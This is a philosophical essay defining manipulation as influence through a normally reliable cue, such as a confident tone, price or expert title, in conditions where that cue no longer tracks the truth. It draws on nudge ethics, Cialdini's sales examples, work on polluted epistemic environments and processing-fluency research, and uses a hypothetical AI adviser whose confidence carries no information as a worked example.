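# Manipulation as the use of a reliable cue where it no longer tracks the truth

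## The objection to the bypassing account and the reply from cue validity

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that philosophers usually distinguish from rational persuasion, which works by offering reasons, and from coercion, which works by force or threat. Guilt trips and gaslighting are everyday examples of manipulation. Calling an influence manipulative is normally a criticism, and it can have practical consequences. For instance, many medical ethicists hold that a patient's consent is not valid if a doctor obtained it by manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative.

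People can seldom check what others tell them, so they rely on cues. A cue is an observable feature, such as a confident tone, from which people infer something they cannot observe, such as accuracy. Psychologists use the word heuristic for a quick rule of judgment that relies on a few cues and ignores other information ("if she sounds sure, believe her"). Such rules often work well, but they work badly when the cue appears without the thing it normally indicates. Language models, the AI systems that generate text, can write as fluently and confidently as a well-informed person whether or not the content is right.

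According to one proposal, an influence is manipulative when it works through a cue that people are normally right to trust, in conditions where the cue no longer tracks the truth. The proposal is a reply to an objection against an older definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason.

### The bypassing account

The older definition, known as the bypassing account, is appealing because manipulation contrasts with rational persuasion, so presumably it works without engaging reason. If a subliminal message to drink Coke really could send people to the fridge, as popular accounts have it, it would be a clear case of manipulation.

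The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) considers several readings of "bypass" and finds that none fits manipulation. Taken literally, an influence bypasses reason only if it produces behaviour with no input from deliberation. Subliminal messages, hypnosis and conditioning would qualify, at least as people imagine them (the real techniques are almost certainly much weaker). A guilt trip would not, because someone who gives in to one has thought about what to do, and the guilt has influenced that thinking. The literal reading therefore excludes most of the manipulation people complain about. Some philosophers loosen it to cover any influence that escapes the target's notice. This brings in misdirection and the subtler effects of wording, but it still leaves out nagging and peer pressure, which are very hard not to notice.

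If the definition of bypassing is loosened again to cover every non-rational influence, the account counts too many things as manipulation. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body move people without telling them anything new, and so does asking them to imagine being on the receiving end of their own conduct. A good suit at a job interview is weak evidence of what the applicant is like on an ordinary working day, yet it would be odd to accuse him of manipulating the panel. A defender of the account can widen "reason" so that emotional appeals count as rational, but must still say which emotional appeals are manipulative, which was the original question.

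People reach a large share of their beliefs and choices by heuristics, or quick rules, which creates a dilemma for the bypassing account. If following a quick rule is not reasoning, then nearly all influence bypasses reason, including a doctor's calm voice and the order of dishes on a menu. If it is reasoning, then hardly any influence does. Even a forged diploma does not bypass reason, because the victim reasons, quickly and sensibly, from the diploma to the training.

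Philosophers have debated this mostly in relation to nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that steer people's choices without removing any option or much altering the incentives. Examples include putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria and making everyone an organ donor unless they opt out. Schmidt and Engelen (2020), in *The ethics of nudging*, report critics' complaint that nudges work through irrational, or at least arational, processes and so fail to treat people as rational. Advocates tend to answer that such processes will be at work anyway, since something has to sit at eye level. This answer is weaker than it seems because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, passengers on a packed subway car can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't make it acceptable to shove a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview. Both sides assume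 that heuristics lie outside reasoning, which the philosophers Neil Levy and Andreas Schmidt deny.

### Levy: nudges as reasons

*Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (Levy, 2019) defines a reason as a consideration for or against an action or a belief. It defines a reasoning mechanism as one whose proper function, the job it exists to do, is to respond to reasons according to their actual force, by changing what a person believes or is disposed to do. A mechanism can fail at its function and still have it, as a smoke alarm does when it goes off over burnt toast. So a heuristic may still be a reasoning mechanism even if it led someone astray on a particular occasion.

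Levy then has to show that the mechanisms on which nudges act do have this function, and he uses an example that seems to count against him. Candidates at the top of a ballot paper get a small advantage. In Australia, where voting is compulsory and voters must number every candidate, some people number the list from top to bottom, and one estimate puts this "donkey vote" at 0.7 per cent of the total. The order is alphabetical or drawn by lot, so it has nothing to do with merit. Following the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, Levy suggests that voters treat first place as an implicit recommendation. Elsewhere, people do tend to put forward what they think best, and giving weight to a recommendation is not usually considered irrational. The same mechanism misfires on a ballot because the order there carries no information. Levy adds that the effect is strongest among voters who know little about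 the candidates, as one would expect if they were treating the order as advice.

Levy extends the point to defaults, using a study of lung specialists. In one group, 54 per cent said they would order a CT scan for a patient with certain symptoms. Another group read that a colleague had already ordered the scan but nobody had yet performed it, and only 29 per cent cancelled it. The researchers attributed the difference to bias because they thought only the clinical facts should matter. Levy replies that another physician's decision is evidence about the patient. He may be right, but the figures alone do not establish this, since mere reluctance to undo what someone else has started would produce the same pattern.

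Levy also addresses apparent signs that heuristics are a poor way of thinking. Tired or distracted people rely more on defaults, which looks like laziness. He answers that people who cannot currently work something out should give more weight to advice, as a layman does with an expert. Heuristics can also keep producing an impression that the person knows is false, but so can explicit arguments. Most people cannot refute a practised climate sceptic point by point, yet they may still know that the conclusion is wrong.

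The worry most relevant to cues is that heuristics may suit an environment that no longer exists. An urge to eat what is at hand served people who could not store food, but it serves people who need to save for retirement badly. Levy grants this but denies that it distinguishes heuristics from careful thought, because careful thought also fails when its inputs are false, and nobody concludes that deliberation is not reasoning. In both cases, he says, the mechanism has received a bad reason. One can therefore nudge people wrongly, for instance by setting a bad default, and the wrong is akin to that of a lie, which supplies the hearer's reasoning with a falsehood rather than bypassing it.

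According to the test in Levy's earlier *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017), a process belongs to reasoning if it "regularly and reliably supports better deliberation", either in general or only within a certain domain. Levy concedes there that the limits of a domain are often hard to draw.

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, challenges Levy's use of the word "misfire" with the example of a tobacco advertisement that makes it salient that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy can say that the mechanism misfires, but unless he can explain what misfiring is without appealing to the verdict that the influence was bad, he has only given the bad cases a name. Parmer is sympathetic to Levy's general view and does not claim to have refuted it. But the gap matters more than Parmer suggests, because once heuristics count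 as reasoning, only misfiring distinguishes dishonest uses of them from honest ones.

### Schmidt: rationality in an environment

Schmidt's 2019 defence of nudging ties rationality to the environment in which a person decides. In his ecological model, a decision is procedurally rational to the extent that the person's procedures, given her psychology, let her reliably achieve her ends in that type of environment. Success through luck does not count as reliable, because the procedure must still work if circumstances change slightly. The procedure need not be conscious, use all the relevant information, or find the best option where a good one will do.

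Schmidt and Engelen contrast this ecological model with the view behind the usual complaint about nudges, that a rational person choosing a pension would study the financial details of each plan. On the ecological model, someone who just takes the employer's default may also be choosing rationally, provided that employers generally pick sensible defaults. If they do not, the same habit is a poor one. Schmidt then argues that because rationality depends on the fit between procedure, person and environment, changing the environment can improve it. When customers want to eat well and reach for whatever they see first, a nudge that puts fruit at eye level makes their habit serve them better, and so makes them more rational in Schmidt's sense.

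The model draws on a psychology research programme that Gigerenzer and his colleagues began in the 1990s. In *The rationality wars* (2024), Gigerenzer traces it to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of scissors, which have to be studied together to understand how they cut. Researchers in this tradition specify a heuristic and then ask in which environments it succeeds. They suspect that many famous "biases" are sensible habits that experimenters have tested in environments where they do not work, and Boudry (2015), in *Can Evolution get us off the Hook?*, notes that poor performance is unsurprising under those conditions. Rebecca Brown, on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, applies the idea to the finding that people favour an operation more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death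 rate. The two figures are equivalent, but the speaker's choice between them may carry information.

Some epistemologists have reached a similar position through work on process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. Dusi, in *Reliabilist Epistemology Meets Bounded Rationality*, objects that many processes are reliable in some environments and unreliable in others, and proposes assessing reliability relative to the environment. Thorstad (2026), in *Ecological rationality without externalism*, classes both process reliabilism and theories of bounded rationality as views on which rationality depends on the environment.

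Levy's and Schmidt's views support each other, but they would describe the victim of a forged diploma differently. Levy would say that she reasoned, but from a bad reason. On Schmidt's definition, a procedure that is rational in most hospitals is not rational in the one where the forger works, so the forger does exploit something less than rational. They also measure success differently. Schmidt measures it by the person's own ends, which a comforting falsehood can serve. A standard for cues to accuracy has to be narrower and depend only on whether the cue goes with the truth.

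### Cue validity and cue use

The psychologist Egon Brunswik had such a standard by the middle of the twentieth century. Cue validity is how strongly a cue goes with the truth in a given environment, meaning the set of speakers, statements and situations over which one calculates it. Cue use is how strongly people's judgments depend on the cue. Researchers commonly express both as correlations. The two can differ greatly, because people may ignore a cue that would have helped them or rely heavily on a worthless one. Brunswik represented both in what he called the lens model, which later psychologists turned into an equation.

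Brunswik called them "ecological validity" and "cue utilization". The first term now causes confusion because most psychologists use it for how closely an experiment's setting and tasks resemble ordinary life. Brunswik meant a property of a cue, and a cue can be useless in a very lifelike experiment or perfect in a bare laboratory task with coloured lights.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose some human advisers make 200 statements, half in a confident tone and half in a hesitant one, and an AI system makes 200, nearly all in a confident tone.

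| | Confident, true | Confident, false | Hesitant, true | Hesitant, false | True overall | Cue validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisers | 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 60% | 0.41 |
| AI adviser | 114 | 76 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 0 |

If the four counts in each row are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, from left to right, the correlation between confidence and truth is (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]. For the humans, this is (4,800 − 800) / √(100 × 100 × 120 × 80), or about 0.41. For the AI, *ad* and *bc* are both 456, so the correlation is 0. Its confident and hesitant statements are both true 60 per cent of the time.

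Suppose a listener believes whatever she hears in a confident tone and disbelieves the rest. With the human advisers, she judges 140 of the 200 statements correctly, ten percentage points better than the 120 she would get right by believing everything. With the AI, she gets 118 right, slightly worse than believing everything. She accepts 20 falsehoods from the humans and 76 from the AI. Her rule is the same in both cases, and the AI is as accurate overall as the human advisers, so comparing their accuracy alone would miss the difference.

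The AI's confidence carries no information about truth because its statements are true equally often in both tones, not because it so often sounds sure of itself. If it still made 190 confident statements but reserved its ten hesitant ones for falsehoods, it would be right just as often overall, and the validity of its confidence would rise to about 0.28.

Cue validity also depends on the choice of environment. If a listener hears equal numbers of statements from the two sources and cannot tell the sources apart, the cue validity over all 400 statements is about 0.23. Confidence can therefore be informative across everything she hears and still be worthless in the half that comes from the AI. A claim that a cue is "unreliable here" is incomplete unless it specifies which environment "here" refers to.

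### The reply as three conditions

With these terms the proposal can take a more exact form. An influence is manipulative when:

1. the cue is normally reliable, in that it goes with the truth in the environments where people came to trust it;
2. the cue is unreliable here, in that its validity is close to zero, or negative, in the environment where the influence takes place;
3. the influence works through the cue, in that the person would have judged differently, or less firmly, without it.

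This avoids the dilemma by counting heuristics as reasoning while still condemning some influence that works through them. The calm doctor is not manipulative as long as calm doctors tend to be competent, but the forger is. The conditions also replace Levy's "misfire" with a measurable drop in the cue's validity between the environment where people learned it and the one where they now encounter it. They do not fully meet Parmer's demands, since they leave open how the mechanism works internally, but one can tell a good use of a cue from a bad one without knowing that.

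Parmer's opening case can serve as a test of the three conditions. A surgeon wants a patient to agree to a hard operation. She can tell him that four in five patients are free of cancer for at least five years afterwards, or that one in five still has it. Suppose surgeons mostly choose the hopeful wording when they think an operation wise, so that the wording is a fair cue to professional opinion and a patient who is swayed by it is not being foolish. If a surgeon uses it with every patient, including those she privately expects to do badly, her choice of wording carries no information about her opinion. If her patient consents because of the wording, all three conditions hold. If he would have consented anyway, the third fails because the cue did not move him, though her conduct may be wrong in other ways.

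The parts of this reply come from different writers, none of whom appears to have combined the three conditions into a definition of manipulation. Levy contributes the idea that an influence can engage a person's reasoning and still wrong them, by giving a sound mechanism a bad input. The idea that a procedure is reliable only relative to an environment comes from Gigerenzer's programme, and Schmidt applies it to the ethics of influence. Brunswik contributes the measure of validity, and his distinction between a cue's validity and its use separates the second condition from the third. Parmer adds that a manipulator can exploit good reasoning itself, but his concern is that designers can rely on people's self-guidance to bring them round to the designers' ends, which is a different complaint from an invalid cue. Levy comes nearest to the whole reply when he compares bad defaults to lies. He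 has also written about people who fake or pollute the cues that others rely on, as have the psychologist Robert Cialdini and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen.

The definition has the awkward consequence that someone can be manipulated into believing the truth, as the case of the two advisers shows. Of the AI's 190 confident statements, 114 are true. A listener who believes one of those because of its tone ends up with a true belief, but the influence still meets all three conditions. A defender of the definition has to accept this, because whether influence counts as manipulation depends on how it produces the belief.

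The cue validity account also leaves open whether the influencer must know that the cue is empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a similar disagreement among philosophers who define manipulation by the bad reasons it introduces. Some require the influencer to regard the reason as bad, while others require only that it be bad. If knowledge is necessary, the surgeon who chose her wording with care is a manipulator, but a colleague who picked up the same phrase in training and never thought about it is not. For the AI adviser, we would then have to find a person who knew about the tone or decide whether the system itself can know such a thing. If knowledge is unnecessary, the AI qualifies without further inquiry, but so does any sincere person who is equally sure of everything he says, and it seems harsh to call him a manipulator.

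## Counterfeit cues before AI

Salespeople exploited reliable cues long before psychologists studied how they did it. In *Influence*, Cialdini describes nearly three years he spent among people who persuade for a living, sometimes answering newspaper advertisements for sales trainees under a false identity. Most of their techniques relied on six principles: reciprocation, consistency, social proof (doing what other people do), liking, authority and scarcity. He argues that people let a single such feature decide whether they say yes because it is normally a good guide.

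### Trigger features and forgeries

Cialdini's first example is the mother turkey, which looks after whatever makes the cheeping sound of a chick and pays little attention to its appearance or smell. Experimenters put a small recorder playing the sound inside a stuffed polecat, an animal turkeys normally attack, and the hen gathered it underneath her. When they switched the recorder off, she attacked it. Cialdini calls the sound a trigger feature. Outside the experiment, only healthy turkey chicks make that noise, so a hen who relies on the sound alone will nearly always do the right thing.

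The psychologist Ellen Langer found something similar when she asked people queuing for a library photocopier to let her go first with five pages. When she gave no reason, 60 per cent agreed. When she added that she was in a rush, 94 per cent did. But 93 per cent also agreed when she said "because I have to make some copies", which was true of everyone in the queue. Cialdini concludes that the word "because" produced the agreement, though he concedes that Langer's other findings show people often respond less mechanically.

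Cialdini's main sales example comes from a friend who owned a jewellery shop in Arizona and could not sell some turquoise pieces, although they were good quality for the money. She scribbled a note telling her head saleswoman to halve the prices. The saleswoman read "½" as "2" and doubled them, and every piece sold. The buyers were mostly well-off tourists who knew little about turquoise and took a high price as a sign of quality. Cialdini defends them on the grounds that price and quality usually go together. People can't become experts in everything they buy, so going by price may be the most rational policy over a lifetime. Going by price failed here because the prices came from a misread note.

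The owner then began doing it on purpose. In the tourist season she raised the price of pieces that weren't selling, and if they still didn't sell, she marked them as reduced and charged the original price. For the tourists, nothing had changed since the accident, and the sale met all three conditions of the cue validity account both times. Only the owner's knowledge was different, which matters only if manipulation requires intent.

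The Drubeck brothers, who ran a tailor's shop in the 1930s, used a false price to make their suits seem better. Sid, the salesman, pretended to be hard of hearing. When a customer asked what a suit cost, Sid called to Harry at the back of the shop, who shouted "forty-two dollars", far more than the true price. Sid then told the customer it was twenty-two. Many customers paid quickly and left before Sid could discover his "mistake". They took the higher price as a sign of the suit's quality and the lower one as a stroke of luck. A customer who thinks he is getting away with something is also unlikely to ask questions. The suit may well have been worth twenty-two dollars, in which case he lost no money, but he still relied on a price that Harry had made up.

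Cialdini does not object to salespeople who use a genuine trigger. An advertiser who truthfully reports that a toothpaste is the best-selling brand gives shoppers useful evidence, and Cialdini calls him a cooperating partner. Cialdini objects to those who "falsify, counterfeit, or misrepresent the evidence that naturally cues our shortcut responses". His examples are the advertiser who hires actors to play satisfied members of the public, the bartender who puts his own notes in the tip jar at the start of a shift, and the nightclub that keeps a queue outside when there is plenty of room inside. He recommends boycotts and public confrontation, and says we should leave such a queue at once and tell the others why.

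This seems excessive for a tip jar, but Cialdini finds it intolerable to make a profit in a way that damages the shortcut itself. He does not object to the profit motive, which he thinks everyone shares to some extent. People who are repeatedly fooled by a false cue will rely on it less, and will then cope less well with other decisions that depend on it. He was still making this point decades later, when Anders (2015) interviewed him about online selling for *New Technologies Persuade in Old Ways*. By then he regarded bloggers and product reviewers as the new authorities, and he still thought that people could not do without shortcuts, although using them leaves us open to anyone who counterfeits the evidence.

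The distinction between genuine and counterfeit triggers is close to the cue validity account of manipulation, but much of what Cialdini describes involves no counterfeit. Clothing shops tell their staff to sell a customer the $495 suit before showing him the $95 sweater, because the sweater then seems cheap. The prices are real, and a price that seems low by contrast was never much of a guide to value. Reciprocation is even less like a cue to the truth. Rhoads and Cialdini, in *The Business of Influence*, describe an experiment in which a researcher's assistant gave some participants a bottle of cola and later asked them to buy raffle tickets. They bought more than the others did, and those who disliked him bought as many as those who liked him. The cola was real, but it was not evidence about the raffle. Cialdini would say that returning favours generally leaves people better off, which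 is probably true, but that makes reciprocation a guide to what is advantageous, not to what is accurate. Anyone who thinks the free cola was manipulative will need a different explanation from the one that fits the Drubecks.

### Levy on polluted environments

People who take advice about vaccines or the climate mostly can't find out later whether it was good, as the buyer of a suit can, so they depend even more on signs that the adviser is competent. In *Bad Beliefs*, Levy (2022) asks why so many people reject what the relevant experts accept. He first blamed failures of rationality, but now thinks that, in the central cases, these people have responded appropriately to the evidence they had. He compares them to a visitor who correctly reads a map from the tourist office but gets lost because pranksters have tampered with it.

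Much of the evidence Levy has in mind is what he calls higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable other evidence is and how other people are responding to it. Someone who can't assess a clinical trial can still notice who accepts its results, how many they are, and whether they seem to be experts who share her values. Levy thinks she is right to give this a lot of weight. But in "epistemically polluted" surroundings, these signs no longer go with what they are supposed to indicate. *The (higher-order) evidential significance of attention and trust* (Dutilh Novaes, 2023) quotes him as writing that "cues for expertise don't correlate well with its actual possession", which is in effect a claim about cue validity.

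Medicine and climate science provide well-known cases of imitation. In the 1950s, after research linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette companies set up a research committee that paid scientists and publicised doubts about the link. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, publishes the reports of a Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change, whose name is easily confused with that of the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel. The American College of Pediatricians is a small, socially conservative group that broke away from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body, which has tens of thousands of members. The drug company Merck paid the publisher Elsevier to produce the *Australasian Journal of Bone and Joint Medicine*, which looked like a peer-reviewed journal but mostly reprinted articles favourable to Merck's products.

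Only the journal closely resembles a forged diploma. The scientists whom the cigarette companies paid had real degrees, and some did respectable work, but the public could not see that the sponsors had an interest in keeping the question open. The members of the American College of Pediatricians include real paediatricians, so the name is accurate, but a parent who hears it will probably assume that the group speaks for the profession. A cue can therefore be counterfeit even though each part of it is genuine, if the property that people infer from it, such as independence or the agreement of most specialists, is missing.

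Imitation of this kind misleads people and also makes them trust real experts less. Suppose a hundred medical bodies with official-sounding names each make the same number of public statements. Ninety are genuine and are right 90 per cent of the time, and ten are impostors and are right 30 per cent of the time. Someone who knows this but can't tell which are which should give any one statement an 84 per cent chance of being true (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3). If half of the bodies are impostors, the figure falls to 60 per cent. The genuine ones are as accurate as before, but a sensible listener has much less reason to act on what they say. Cialdini's worry about worn-out shortcuts therefore applies to medical advice too, where the stakes are higher than with toothpaste. A parent may ignore a sound warning about measles for this reason without ever having believed an impostor.

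A definition of manipulation that covers only people who fall for the fake misses this second kind of damage. On the cue validity account, the parent is not a victim of manipulation, because no counterfeit cue changed her mind in the way its maker wanted. But counterfeiters have still left her worse off, along with the honest paediatrician she no longer believes.

As a remedy, Levy proposes epistemic engineering, his term for managing the environment in which people form beliefs. He suggests, for example, making it harder for people to give themselves "an unearned appearance of expertise". He acknowledges that this could be called manipulation, because it changes minds by rearranging cues, and replies that nudges can give people reasons. The cue validity account offers a simpler answer, which is that removing fake colleges makes the remaining signs of expertise more reliable, whereas the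 fake colleges make such signs less reliable.

### Nguyen on hostile conditions

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen shares Levy's suspicion of explanations that blame the believer, such as those that explain conspiracy theories by gullibility and other intellectual vices. In his 2022 lecture *Hostile Epistemology*, he proposes to study instead how features of the environment exploit weaknesses that any limited being must have. There is far too much to know, so everyone has to reason in a hurry. In one week, he says, he failed to look into the new brand of vitamins he had bought for his children, the background of the doctor he saw at a walk-in clinic, and whether his university's grading spreadsheet still calculated grades correctly.

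He draws on the philosopher of science William Wimsatt for a point close to Gigerenzer's, that a heuristic depends on a particular context and fails when the context changes. His own example is the rule that the better the label on a bottle of alcohol looks, the worse the drink is. He thinks the rule works at the moment because people with a background in marketing have started many new alcohol companies, while the small producers who care most about flavour tend not to bother with design. But for years the rule kept him away from an excellent local rye whose maker had an artist in the family. And if enough drinkers adopted it, the marketing people could commission plain labels. Here the popularity of a cue gives people a reason to fake it, so wide use may make it less valid.

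Nguyen is most interested in a rule for deciding when to stop thinking. Nobody can investigate a question fully before deciding whether it deserves investigation, so people need a rough signal that they can move on. He suggests that they use the feeling of clarity, the sense that things have fallen into place. His argument, first made in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), depends on distinguishing this feeling from understanding, which requires a grasp of how things really are. The two are somewhat correlated, as the burn of a hard workout is with getting fitter. It is reasonable to go by the feeling as long as the correlation is moderate. But anyone who can produce the feeling without the understanding can get people to stop inquiring. A conspiracy theory may do this very well, because many confusing events suddenly seem to fit a single explanation.

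If Nguyen is right, false clarity does more harm than most counterfeit cues. A shopper who trusts a misleading price may still examine the stone. Someone who feels that she has understood a subject has no obvious reason to look further, so the cue that misled her also keeps her from discovering the error. Nguyen describes the lecture as impressionistic, and its argument depends on the assumption that people treat clarity as a signal to stop inquiring. That sounds plausible, although people also keep returning to satisfying theories, and some conspiracy theorists read a great deal. Perhaps clarity stops them from asking whether the theory is true but not from collecting more details about it.

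He also argues that conditions can be hostile without a hostile person. Somebody makes a minefield hostile, and a thicket of thorns evolved to be hostile, but Mars is hostile to humans even though nothing intended or evolved to harm them. He compares this to junk food. A company that tries out different recipes and keeps whichever sells best will, after enough rounds, be selling food that exploits people's weakness for sugar and salt, even if it never meant to.

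Rhoads and Cialdini describe the same process among salespeople. Those whose techniques work stay in business and teach them to trainees, while the others drop their techniques or go broke. Effective techniques therefore accumulate even when nobody understands them, and a young salesman may learn to show the expensive suit first without ever asking why. The process favors whatever gets people to say yes, so it keeps counterfeit cues as readily as genuine ones unless customers find out and stay away.

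### The dispute over deference

Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, agree with Levy that cleaning up the epistemic environment does more good than teaching critical thinking. But they reject what they take to be his further claim, that it is rational to defer without much questioning to whomever one's own group treats as an authority. They say this makes rationality too easy, because a creationist who believes his preacher would then be as rational as someone who believes a geologist. Levy tells of nineteenth-century explorers who ignored life-saving advice about diet from indigenous people. Simpson and Handfield point out that the explorers deferred to others all the time, about navigation for instance, and got into trouble because they deferred only to their own kind.

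Simpson and Handfield distinguish markers of expertise, such as a professor's title, from manifestations of expertise, such as the quality of her reasoning. Novices can easily recognise markers, but these don't help when two people with the same markers disagree. Assessing manifestations would settle the disagreement, but novices lack the knowledge to do it. Simpson and Handfield think that people often manage something in between. In their example, a clever and charismatic cult leader predicts the end of the world. When the day passes, he explains that it will actually happen in a year. A worried follower asks another credible person, who tells him that he has joined a cult. The follower can't understand the leader's astronomy, and the leader still has all the same markers, but the follower can see that the story doesn't add up. They say he ought to stop believing it.

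They add that Levy's own programme depends on this sort of judgment, since somebody has to decide which journals and colleges are sound, and can't do that by deferring to whoever looks authoritative.

Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, replies that they have misread him, and admits that his presentation was partly to blame. He holds that deference is rational because testimony from apparent experts is evidence, and people update on it roughly as probability theory says they should. His claim is not that deference is rational because it helps the group. For most of history, trusting doctors did not bring patients closer to the truth about treatment, yet patients were almost certainly rational to trust them. He also does not recommend uncritical deference. People automatically consider whether a speaker is likely to be competent, whether she has a motive to mislead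 them, and whether her claims are plausible. These abilities develop as people normally grow up, so he expects little from efforts to train them further.

In discussing the cult, Levy rejects the rule that one should distrust anyone who seems to be explaining away a failure. Climate sceptics apply the same rule to climate scientists, whom they accuse of switching from "global warming" to "climate change" when the weather turned cold. Levy says that laypeople who think they have caught experts out should usually conclude that the mistake is their own, and should not decide otherwise without help from someone with the expertise.

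This is a good objection to the rule, but it doesn't help the follower much. He has already consulted one other credible person, and Levy's advice to enlist an expert leaves him to decide who counts as one, which was his original problem. Simpson and Handfield are more convincing about the follower, and Levy is more convincing about the climate sceptic, who feels just as sure as the follower that the story doesn't add up. Neither side offers a test that a novice could use to tell which of the two situations he is in.

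Much of this dispute is less important to the cue validity account than it seems. Both sides accept that people have to rely on experts, and neither would call a patient irrational for trusting a forged diploma that she had no reason to doubt. They disagree about people who have had some warning. A follower who ignores a failed prophecy may be less than rational, but the leader's authority can still be an empty cue that works on him, since his carelessness doesn't make the cue any more valid. If the carelessness is extreme, though, it may be unclear whether the cue is misleading a sound habit or merely triggering a bad one.

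Levy ends his reply by saying that people are already good at detecting the features that make testimony look reliable. He says we need the detection of these features to be "better correlated with their actual possession". In Brunswik's terms, he thinks people's cue use is fine but cue validity needs repair.

### Vigilance and incentives

The philosopher Daniel Williams doubts that polluted cues explain most bad beliefs. He argues that humans evolved to be sophisticated and suspicious learners who don't simply copy the people around them. If so, it is puzzling that unfounded beliefs are so common in politics, where people have every reason to expect deception. He answers that people often benefit from such beliefs. Dutilh Novaes quotes his description of humans as "highly competitive, hypocritical, self-deceiving, status-seeking, coalitional primates", which differs considerably from Levy's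 picture of a faultless map reader.

A blog post called *The Social Roots of Irrationality* likewise argues that bad beliefs are often responses to social incentives, and that it is a mistake to think of them as the product of propaganda and popular credulity. For instance, a man whose friends all regard climate change as a hoax would suffer socially for disagreeing with them, while his own opinion has practically no effect on the climate. He therefore has a reason to share their belief whether or not it is true. The remedy would then be to change which beliefs and ways of reasoning people reward.

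Williams's explanation challenges the third condition of the cue validity account, that the influence works through the cue. If the man would have found some reason to reject climate science anyway, the official-looking panel gave him something to cite but did not change his mind. The panel's authority may still be counterfeit, but it serves this reader more than it deceives him. If Levy is right, people who learn who is behind the panel should become less confident in its conclusions, whereas if Williams is right, many of them will keep their view and find another source.

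Levy's reply to Simpson and Handfield does not address this argument, but parts of the reply are relevant. He agrees with Williams that people are vigilant, and he accepts that incentives shape what people say they believe. In a 2020 poll, half of Americans said they either believed or were unsure about the QAnon theory that there are satanic child abusers at the top of government. Levy thinks many such answers are insincere, because people report beliefs to annoy opponents, to show which side they are on, or for fun. This protects his view that real beliefs respond to evidence, but it does not account for Williams's self-deceivers, who mean what they say.

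Dutilh Novaes looks instead at the incentives of those who produce the false cues. Trusting someone, she says, requires thinking her both competent and well disposed towards you, and a person determined to mislead will fake both. He may pose as an expert and as one of us. Levy defends trusting people who share one's values, arguing that they are less likely to exploit us, but people get exploited by their own side too. He also suggests that our exposure is limited because we notice when things go badly, as voters do when the economy falters. Dutilh Novaes finds this too optimistic. She expects those who profit from false cues to fight any attempt to remove them, and cites Brazil in 2022, where the Supreme Court's efforts against disinformation about electronic voting set off a bitter political battle.

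Williams and Levy could both be right about different people. Levy's account fits a parent who looks up a vaccine and finds the wrong college of paediatricians, since she doesn't particularly want to be misled. Williams's account better fits an activist who forwards the same page because it annoys his opponents. To learn which of them is more typical, one would have to vary the cue while holding the incentives fixed and see whether belief changes. Counting how many people read the page, or even how many believe it, would not show this.

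## Fluent writing

Well-written text can win a reader's trust in two ways. It may be easy to take in, and people tend to believe what they take in easily. Psychologists have studied this effect as processing fluency, the felt ease of reading or understanding a statement. Good writing may also suggest that the author worked hard on the text or knows the subject, an effect economists have studied mostly in job applications.

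Ease and polish don't always go together. A scientific paper full of long words is hard to read but may look like the work of an expert, while an advertising jingle is easy to follow but does little for its author's reputation. People take ease as a sign that a statement is true, and polish as a sign that its author is able or diligent. Language models can produce both easy and polished prose at almost no cost, so they could make either cue unreliable, but the evidence about each is different.

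### Why easy statements seem true

In 1977 Lynn Hasher and her colleagues asked people to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). The statements included a true one, that lithium is the lightest metal, and a false one, that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947 (it was founded in 1949). At a second session the participants rated forty statements, twenty of which they had heard before, and they gave the repeated ones higher ratings. Many laboratories have since found the same effect, which psychologists call the truth effect.

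In their review *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) report that repetition makes statements more believable even when people don't recognise them. This suggests that the effect doesn't come only from people remembering a statement and counting that as confirmation. In a 1992 experiment by Ian Begg and his colleagues, participants heard some statements from a man and some from a woman, and learned that everything one of them said was false. Later they were still more likely to believe that speaker's statements than ones they had never heard. Apparently, they had forgotten who said what but found the statements easier to process, and took that ease as a sign of truth.

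If ease is responsible, other ways of producing it should work too. Reber and the psychologist Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in type that contrasted either strongly or weakly with the background. People more often believed the statements that were easier to see. In another study, people found aphorisms truer when they rhymed, so "birds of a feather flock together" was more convincing than "birds of a feather flock conjointly". These results are more troubling than Hasher's because hearing a claim several times may be weak evidence for it, but the colour of the type is not evidence at all. Schwarz (2023) notes more generally that ease affects judgments of truth even when its source is incidental.

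The effect is modest, and researchers mostly study it with statements whose truth people don't know. Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, gave 71 students 120 statements so obscure that their truth made no difference to the answers. The students accepted 58.7 per cent of the statements they had seen half an hour earlier, where 50 per cent would have meant no effect. The effect also seems to depend on contrast, as it is especially strong when an easy statement follows several that are harder to process. So if everything a person reads becomes equally smooth, smoothness may affect their judgments less, though nobody seems to have tested this with AI-generated text.

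### When ease is evidence of truth

Psychologists have often treated the truth effect as a bias. Reber and Unkelbach ask instead whether relying on fluency could be a good way of forming beliefs, and they use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let *T* mean that a statement is true and *F* that it feels fluent. Then:

P(*T* | *F*) = P(*F* | *T*) P(*T*) / [P(*F* | *T*) P(*T*) + P(*F* | not *T*) P(not *T*)]

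Fluency is evidence of truth if noticing it should make a person more confident in the statement, that is, if P(*T* | *F*) is greater than P(*T*). Dividing both sides by P(*T*) and multiplying by the expression in square brackets turns this into:

P(*F* | *T*) > P(*F* | *T*) P(*T*) + P(*F* | not *T*) P(not *T*)

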